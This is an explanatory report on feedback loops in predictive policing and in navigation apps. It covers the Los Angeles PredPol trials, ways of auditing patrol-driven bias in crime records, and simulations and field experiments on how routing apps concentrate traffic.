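### The Los Angeles trials

Mohler and colleagues ran a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, an algorithm and a human analyst separately marked 20 boxes of 150 by 150 metres for each shift. Officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two kinds. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims often report.

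The algorithm's boxes contained about twice as much crime as the analysts'. Mohler and colleagues estimated that 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes prevented about one crime, which at average patrol levels meant a 7.4 percent reduction. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of research on crime programmes, describes the difference between the two estimates as significant. But the difference is smaller than its standard error, and two members of the research team later wrote that the data are too imprecise to establish one.

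The 7.4 percent figure also doesn't come directly from the randomisation. It comes from comparing days with more and less patrol time, and officers patrolled the boxes when they had time to spare. A day with many crimes leaves officers less spare time, so patrol time and crime could move in opposite directions even if patrols deterred nobody. It is cleaner to compare days by which map was randomly drawn. The crime counts in the paper imply about 1 percent less crime on days with the algorithm's map than on days with the analyst's, but the margin of error is at least six percentage points either way, so the result is consistent with a useful improvement or with none.

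The later paper, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), examined arrests in the same trial. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the patrol boxes and days when analysts did. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. Arrests and crime were both about twice as high inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

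This is evidence against a large immediate change in who gets arrested. It does not show whether arrests were already biased under both methods, or whether stops and searches changed. The trial also could not detect a slow feedback loop, because the two methods alternated by day in the same divisions and used the same crime records, so anything officers discovered on an algorithm day could also influence the analyst's next map. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, and three other members of the team behind the 2015 paper served on its board of advisors.

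In one division, an average of 62 percent of the algorithm's boxes were in the same places 30 days later, compared with 3 percent of the analyst's. The algorithm therefore concentrated patrols on the same places far more persistently than the analyst did, which would strengthen any feedback loop between patrols and crime records. This persistence could reflect stable differences in crime, since the algorithm used a year of data.

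Other trials have had mixed results. Akpinar and colleagues describe one in Shreveport, Louisiana, with no significant reduction in crime, and one in Pittsburgh with a 34 percent drop in serious violent crime in temporary hot spots. Pittsburgh officers made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols, so new arrests could hardly have driven the forecasts there.

### When patrols deter crime

If patrols prevent crime, the feedback works in the opposite direction. When the software forecasts many burglaries in a place, officers patrol there and deter burglars, so the forecast turns out too high. The police then record less crime there, and the software may send the next patrols elsewhere.

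Suppose two places would have 10 and 8 burglaries a month without patrols, and patrolling a place for a month prevents 30 percent of its burglaries. Officers patrol the first place, and its burglaries fall to 7. The second place now has more burglaries, so officers move there. Its burglaries fall to 5.6, and the first place returns to 10. If the software uses only the latest month's data, patrols keep switching between the two places. Using data from more months would make the switches less frequent.

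The two loops can operate at once. Let r be the share of crimes that residents report, q the share of the remaining crimes that patrols discover, and d the share that patrols prevent. Patrols multiply the number of recorded crimes by

(1 − d) × [r + (1 − r)q] / r

For burglary, with invented but plausible values of r = 50 percent, q = 2 percent and d = 10 percent, the result is 0.92, so recorded burglaries fall by 8 percent. For drug dealing, with r = 1 percent, q = 5 percent and the same d, the result is about 5.4. The same patrols could therefore make a place look safer in the burglary records and far more dangerous in the drug records.

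The Los Angeles trial offers weak evidence of deterrence. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes captured 4.7 percent of crimes (46) on days when officers didn't receive the boxes and 3.9 percent (38) on days when they did. Mohler and colleagues expected such a drop, but chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Deterrence also hides the information needed to judge a forecast. *Censored Semi-Bandits* (2019) treats prevented crimes as censored data, because crimes that were planned but never happened don't enter the records. A quiet month in a patrolled place could mean that the patrols worked or that there was nothing to prevent. Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times and locations to the forecasting model, which would let it account for the patrols' effect, provided that some similar places went without patrols.

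### Tests for a monitor

A monitor should first separate incidents that police discover from those the public reports, then calculate how concentrated each group is, for example as the share that comes from the busiest 5 percent of places. If discovered incidents become more concentrated while emergency calls do not, patrols are a likely cause.

| In places with extra patrols | If patrols only discover more crime | If patrols only deter crime |
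|---|---|---|
| Discovered incidents | Rise | Don't rise |
| Emergency calls about crime | No change | Fall |
| Crime in victim surveys | No change | Falls |
| The software's next forecast | Rises | Falls |

Emergency calls don't depend directly on where officers are, but people may stop calling if they distrust the police or can speak to an officer on the street. Victim surveys avoid that problem but are usually too small for local comparisons. If Bogotá's 10,000 respondents were divided equally among its 19 districts, about 68 of those in Kennedy would be victims. An estimate that 28 percent of them reported the crime would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, more than half the difference between the districts with the lowest and highest reporting rates. Surveys also capture few offences without a direct victim, such as drug dealing, where the discovery loop is strongest.

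Randomising some patrols gives clearer evidence. Each month, the force could take the 100 places with the highest forecasts and patrol a random 50 of them. If the patrolled places have higher forecasts than the other 50 the following month, patrols add more crimes to the records by discovering them than they remove by deterring them. Lower forecasts would mean the opposite. Comparing emergency calls from the two groups would also show how much crime the patrols prevented. If the places average one recorded crime a month, detecting a 10 percent difference with 80 percent power takes about 1,500 monthly observations in each group, or two and a half years. Several divisions working together could finish sooner. The places should be far enough apart that patrols in one don't affect another.

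The force should also send some patrols to random places that the software did not pick. If officers discover an incident on 5 percent of visits to the places it picked, the force needs about 900 visits to each kind of place to detect a rate half as high elsewhere with 80 percent power. If the software forecasts ten times as much crime in the places it picked but officers discover incidents at similar rates in both, the forecasts mostly reflect where officers used to go. Officers should follow the same instructions everywhere and not know which visits are random, as with the identical maps in Los Angeles. Otherwise they may search harder where they expect to find something.

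If a force won't randomise, the monitor can look for a jump in discovered incidents at the software's cut-off, for example between the places ranked 20th and 21st. The monitor can also measure accuracy on days when officers don't receive the forecasts. This removes the effect of that day's patrols, though the software will still have learned from records that earlier patrols influenced.

### Use and regulation up to 2026

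Predictive policing remains in use, although Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 and Santa Cruz, California, banned the practice the same year. Semsar and colleagues report that Baltimore's police have used predictive models since around 2018, without first evaluating how they were likely to behave there long term. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites West Midlands Police's knife-crime model as a British example. It warns that feedback is a greater risk for offences that officers discover themselves, for instance through stop and search.

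Some newer systems choose people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt, citing the news site 404 Media, reported that US Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police, who stopped drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the results of those stops feed back into the analysis, the system will receive new data only on the kinds of drivers it already selects. Testing the system with random stops would mean stopping more people without suspicion, so an auditor would probably have to use stops that police made for unrelated reasons.

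Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban applies to predictions about individuals, so it doesn't generally cover software that ranks places. A police force can therefore comply while its patrols still determine which crimes it records.

Outside audits have usually had to rely on incomplete data. The Markup (2021) analysed PredPol's actual predictions, which Lum and Isaac had been unable to do. According to the summary in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing*, the software often made orders of magnitude more predictions in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. Residents of those neighbourhoods would bear the burden of extra patrols, but differences in crime, reporting or past policing could each have produced the pattern.

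*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (November 2026) audits crime records by grouping areas with similar records and flagging those whose reporting differs from that of their peers. It doesn't estimate how much crime is missing from the records or explain why it is missing. It could help an auditor decide where to run a survey, but if heavy patrols have distorted the records of a whole group of similar areas, it won't flag any of them.

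To test for feedback, an auditor also needs to know where officers went. The Los Angeles researchers knew this because officers logged their arrival and departure on in-car computers. Without such logs, an auditor can't calculate hit rates per visit or apply the correction that Ensign and colleagues propose. A regulator could require police forces to keep these logs with every forecast and to record whether a resident or a patrol reported each incident.

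## Navigation services and the concentration of traffic

A navigation app's feedback loop is much faster than the one in policing, because a driver who follows a recommendation adds to the traffic on that road within minutes. Google Maps forecasts traffic from live user data and historical records (Wang, 2026, *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic*). Such an app estimates how long each possible route will take and usually recommends the fastest. Drivers who follow the recommendation slightly slow the traffic on that route and leave more room on the others. Their phones record the new speeds, which go into the next forecasts and eventually into the historical data.

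### Two roads and one app

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) uses a game with two identical roads, A and B, between the same two places. A trip on either road takes 20 + 80p minutes, where p is the share of drivers on that road. If drivers split evenly, every trip takes 60 minutes.

Suppose habit leads 70 percent of drivers to take road A and the rest to take road B. The trip takes 76 minutes on A and 44 on B, for an average of 66.4. An app with live data sends its users to B until the two roads take equally long. It can do this if at least 29 percent of drivers follow it and the rest keep to their habits. Everyone then takes 60 minutes, so the variance of travel times between drivers falls from 215 to zero, and a forecast of 60 minutes is right for all of them. The average trip is 6.4 minutes shorter, but it is 16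 minutes longer for people who had always used B.

Old data can have the opposite effect. Suppose drivers now split evenly on average, but the share who would choose A without an app varies randomly from day to day with a standard deviation of five percentage points. For every minute by which the app shows A to be slower, another 0.5 percent of all drivers choose B instead. On a morning when 55 percent would choose A without the app, A would be eight minutes slower than B. With live data, enough drivers switch to reduce A's share to 52.8 percent. If the app shows the previous day's times, drivers don't correct the imbalance that morning. The next day, 4 percent of drivers switch from A to B to avoid a queue that is no longer there.

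| What drivers see | Variance of A's travel time |
|---|---|
| No forecasts | 16 |
| Live times | 4.9 |
| Yesterday's times | 44 |
| Average of the last two days | 21 |
| Yesterday's times, with half as many followers | 19 |

If drivers respond 50% more strongly, live data reduce the variance further, to 3.3. With yesterday's times, the swings grow until almost everyone takes the same road on a given day and a different one the next. An observer who knew this pattern could forecast it perfectly in private, so outcome variance can be high even when residual variance is low. But publishing that forecast would change what drivers do.

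In *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021) found the same dependence on delay in a model where cars continuously enter two roads. With short delays, traffic settled after a disturbance. Beyond a critical delay, the swings in traffic grew until one road jammed, drivers crowded onto the other, and that jammed too. Averaging past travel times helped when the delay was long but made things worse when the data were nearly current, because an average is partly out of date.

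Even live data have some delay. In a simulation of a stalled vehicle and a bypass, *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) attributes strong swings in travel time to information that could be no more recent than the last completed trip along the route. Modern apps can reduce this delay by measuring speeds along the way, but conditions may still change before a driver reaches the road.

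Ezaki and colleagues played their game with groups of 50 AI agents, all running the same GPT model. When the agents knew only their own past travel times, almost all of them switched roads every day, and the average trip took 96 minutes. A daily tip naming the less crowded road cut the average to 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many others might follow the tip, about 96 percent of the agents stayed on one road and trips averaged 95 minutes, although an agent could have saved more than an hour by switching alone. Travel times hardly changed from day to day, so they would have been easy to forecast. Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. Agents running two other families of AI model also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but didn't settle on a single road.

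### The fastest route for one driver and for everyone

In 1952 the transport researcher John Wardrop distinguished two ways traffic might divide between routes. In a user equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching alone, so all the routes in use between two places take equally long and no unused route is faster. In a system optimum, the average travel time is as low as possible. An even split between the two identical roads is both a user equilibrium and a system optimum.

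The user equilibrium and the optimum differ in a network known as Braess's paradox. The first leg of the northern route takes a number of hours equal to the share of drivers using it, so half an hour if half of them do, and the second leg always takes one hour. The southern route has the same legs in the opposite order. A short link, which takes no time to cross, lets drivers combine the first leg of the northern route with the second leg of the southern one, avoiding both one-hour legs. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) gives an average time of 2 hours at the user equilibrium, where everyone uses the link, and 1.5 hours at the optimum, where half the drivers take each route and nobody uses the link.

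The optimum is hard to maintain because a single driver who crossed would finish in one hour. An app that recommends each driver's fastest route would therefore undo it. At the equilibrium, a forecast of two hours is a fixed point. All the traffic is on one route, every forecast is correct, and everyone takes half an hour longer than necessary.

*Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models two routes with limited capacity and varies the share of drivers who use a navigation app. When users follow the app closely, traffic approaches a user equilibrium, and a high share of users is likely to make the network less efficient. Some traffic may then queue at the start, unable to enter either route. A company that measured travel times only on the routes would miss that wait.

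Services could aim for the system optimum instead. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a centralised strategy that cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30 percent, saving individuals one to three minutes. But the strategy depends on drivers accepting routes that are not always the fastest for them.

### Florence, Milan and Rome

The most detailed evidence that navigation services concentrate traffic comes from *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, a simulation study by Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024). They used GPS records to estimate how many cars travel between each pair of one-kilometre squares during the morning peak in three Italian cities. They requested routes for these trips from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom's service, and ran the traffic in SUMO, a program that simulates individual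 vehicles, queues and junctions.

For each service, the researchers raised the adoption rate from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They chose at random which cars followed the service and repeated each simulation ten times with different choices. The other cars took a randomly altered version of the fastest route, to imitate drivers with imperfect knowledge. They defined route diversity as the number of road segments that at least one car uses.

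| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in route diversity at full adoption, heavy traffic | 11.8–14.3% | 3.8–6.9% | 9.7–14.3% |
| Largest rise in route diversity at low adoption | 1.05% | 0.34% | 0.41% |
| CO₂ per car at full adoption, light traffic | 2.2–5.0% lower | 6.6–11.1% lower | 3.7% lower to 2.4% higher |
| Adoption rate with the lowest CO₂, heavy traffic | 70–80% | 60–100% | 20–70% |
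| Share of CO₂ on major roads, from no adoption to full adoption | 18% to 36% | 10% to 26% | 26% to 34% |

Route diversity rose slightly until adoption reached 25 to 50 percent, depending on the navigation service, and then fell. Results varied very little across the ten runs. Traffic moved towards highways and main arteries, which make up only about 6 percent of the road network.

Concentration didn't always raise emissions. In heavy traffic in Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut CO₂ by 19 to 22 percent at full adoption, apparently because they moved cars onto main roads that had room for them. In Rome, the main roads were already busy, and four services eventually raised emissions above their level with no app in use, by as much as 9.1 percent for Bing Maps. TomTom's eco-routing, which accounts for fuel consumption, followed much the same pattern. It optimises each trip separately,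 and many drivers on the same economical route can still cause a jam.

A simpler simulation on a grid of streets helps explain the difference. When all cars made the same trip, emissions kept falling as routes converged, but the reduction levelled off when two streams of traffic crossed in the middle.

The size of the fall in route diversity depends partly on how the simulation models drivers without an app. It multiplied their expected time on each road segment by a random number between 1 and 5, so two drivers making the same trip could easily choose different routes. Real drivers without an app may all know the same main road. The results were consistent when the researchers changed the upper limit to 3 or 7, which supports the direction of the effect, but measuring how varied routes would be without an app would require data on real drivers.

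The more important limit for studying feedback is that the simulation leaves out most of the loop. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services had to rely on typical traffic for that time of day. The recommendations didn't respond to jams in the simulation, and no forecasting model learned from the traffic it had caused. The study therefore shows that similar requests produce similar routes, but not whether repeated forecasting makes the routes converge further or makes travel times easier to predict.

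The researchers expect feedback to strengthen the concentration and say their results are probably an underestimate. The two-road example gives a reason to doubt this, because live data would send some drivers away from a main road once it filled up, which could increase route diversity when adoption is high.

### Counting roads and measuring traffic

Counting the segments in use also ignores how many cars use each one. If 100 cars use two roads, the count is two whether they split evenly or 99 of them take the same road. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared traffic shares gives an effective number of roads, which is 2 for the even split and 1.02 for the uneven one. A monitor should report both measures, calculated from samples with the same number of trips.

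A city's layout limits how far traffic can spread. Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*, measure this potential with a score called DiverCity:

DiverCity = number of near-shortest routes × (1 − average overlap between them)

A near-shortest route takes at most 30 percent longer than the fastest one, and the method considers up to ten routes per trip. One 24-kilometre trip in Mumbai had six such routes, but they overlapped so much that the trip scored only 2.18. A trip of the same length in Tokyo scored 9. Across 56 cities, the score for a typical trip ranged from 5.3 in Mumbai to 8.7 in Tokyo. Scores were lower near highways and ring roads because most near-shortest routes there use the same fast road.

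In travel-time data from TomTom, 12.5 percent of trips with DiverCity scores near 0 were among the most congested, compared with 2.2 percent of trips with scores near 10. This is a correlation, and places with few alternative routes may differ in other ways. DiverCity depends only on the road network, so it wouldn't change if every driver in a city started following the same app.

### Evidence from real roads

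A navigation app's mistakes show how much traffic it can move. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed. Loupia (2026) reports in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that the app sent drivers onto a single-track country road, and residents of three Perthshire villages couldn't leave home. The error resembles a natural experiment because the app's recommendation changed while the main road stayed open. But it provides little evidence about how much traffic the app moves on ordinary days, when the alternatives differ by only a few minutes.

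Google's best-known estimate of its app's benefits comes from another simulation. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Cabannes and colleagues modelled Salt Lake City on a day in December 2020 and rerouted a random set of cars, equal in number to the trips for which people had requested navigation. Rerouting cut these cars' travel time by an average of 6.5 percent and their CO₂ emissions by 1.7 percent. The simulation updated travel times every ten minutes and used them to choose routes for later cars, so it included the short-term loop that the Italian study left out. But the paper reports savings only for the rerouted cars, at a time when the pandemic had reduced traffic, and doesn't measure route diversity.

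Google later ran an experiment on real roads, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). The company selected roughly 100 congested road segments in each of ten American cities. For six months, it alternated each whole city between days when its algorithm steered trips away from these segments if another route took a similar time and days when the algorithm worked as usual. The experiment changed the recommended route for fewer than 2 percent of the trips the company observed.

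Speeds rose by about 2 percent on the selected segments. Across all roads that gained or lost traffic, they rose by about 0.35 percent, or 0.5 percent at the busiest times. In Atlanta, cars moved from a central highway to many roads around the edge of the city. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), quoting SFGate, reports that speeds rose by about 4.6 percent in areas where the researchers had targeted highways, such as Los Angeles.

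This is good evidence that traffic is more concentrated than it needs to be, and that an app can spread it out. It doesn't show that the app caused the concentration, because drivers also had navigation on the ordinary days, and drivers without apps might have crowded onto the same highways. Arora and Kreidieh's account also doesn't report whether the app's predicted arrival times became more or less accurate.

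### Would concentration make arrival times more accurate?

Concentration could help or harm the forecasts. More cars on a road give the app more speed measurements to learn from, and main roads may have steadier travel times than side streets. But travel times on a busy road are more sensitive to small changes in traffic. In a formula that traffic engineers often use, delay grows with the fourth power of traffic volume, so if the volume on a road doubles, a 10 percent fluctuation changes the travel time by 16 times as many minutes.

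Suppose the squared error of arrival forecasts averages 4 on main roads and 9 on side streets, with half of all trips on each. The overall average is 6.5. If 80 percent of trips move to the main roads, the overall average falls to 5, even though neither kind of road has become more regular. But if the extra traffic raises the main-road error to 6, the overall average is 6.6, slightly higher than before the shift.

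To find out which effect is larger, a company could compare its usual routing with a version that spreads traffic, as Google did. It would record the forecast and actual arrival times of every trip, for the same mix of starting points and destinations. If traffic used a smaller effective number of roads under the more concentrated version, and a frozen forecasting model had a lower error, then concentration would have improved accuracy. Freezing the model rules out retraining as the explanation. Measuring the error separately for each road would show whether traffic on the roads had become more regular or drivers had only moved to roads that were already more regular.

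The company must randomise whole cities or periods rather than individual drivers, because drivers in both groups share the roads. If 70 percent of drivers habitually take A, and the company reroutes randomly chosen drivers to B until the roads are equally fast, the rerouted drivers and those left on A all take 60 minutes. Comparing the two groups shows no effect, although both have saved 16 minutes. An unexpected jam would also make the arrival forecasts less accurate for both groups. *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023) describes switchbacks as one of the most popular ways to avoid this bias. Internet links have a similar problem, and *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) used data from two simultaneous experiments to check that a switchback would have estimated the total effect accurately.

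Google's experiment may have been large enough for this question. Suppose the average squared error in a city varies by about 30 percent from day to day because of weather and accidents. Detecting a 10 percent difference in one city with 80 percent power then takes about 130 days under each version. Ten cities over six months of weekdays provide about 650 city-days per version, enough to detect a difference of about 5 percent if the days are independent.

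If the routing switches daily, however, a forecasting model trained mostly on ordinary days might do worse on days with the new routing simply because they are unusual. Training a separate model for each type of routing, or switching in blocks of several weeks, would reduce this problem. Training would select for concentration only if the company chose routes, or versions of its routing algorithm, by how accurately it predicted arrival times.

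### Spreading drivers out

Apps already offer alternative routes, but these often share most of their roads. Routes with no roads in common are usually much longer than the fastest one. Route diversification methods try to reduce the overlap without making the routes much longer, for example by adding a time penalty to each road on the first route before searching for the second.

Cornacchia, Lemma and Pappalardo (2024), in *Popularity-based Alternative Routing*, point out that alternative routes can differ from one another and still all use busy roads. Their algorithm, Polaris, treats roads as slower if they attract traffic from many parts of the city. This would eventually make the quiet roads popular, so Polaris can recalculate popularity after the first round of penalties and penalise the newly popular roads too. In simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome, it cut CO₂ by up to 23.57 percent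 compared with the best competing methods. It did about as well as an algorithm that coordinates all the cars centrally. The researchers didn't compare it with commercial services, whose recommendations respond to real rather than simulated traffic.

Cities can also make the main roads less attractive. In the DiverCity study, lowering speed limits on highways and other major roads increased potential route diversity in most cities, with the largest gains at a 50 percent reduction, but brought no benefit in Mumbai. Moderate reductions had little effect on travel times.

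Giving drivers different information can also help. In Ezaki and colleagues' game, groups of 20 AI agents averaged 71 minutes when all saw the previous day's times. The average fell to 65 when five received the tip and warning instead, but it rose to 95 when all 20 did. A company would therefore have to know how drivers respond before deciding how many should receive each message.

Spreading traffic has drawbacks for drivers and residents. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) treats drivers' trust as something a planner can use up, since a diversion that proves slower than the usual route may make people less willing to follow the next one. Through traffic brings noise and pollution to side streets. Faster roads may also attract new trips. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the ten-city study, told SFGate that the researchers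 had kept their changes small because if traffic improved too much, more people would start driving and erase the benefit. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the cities or the drivers it rerouted.
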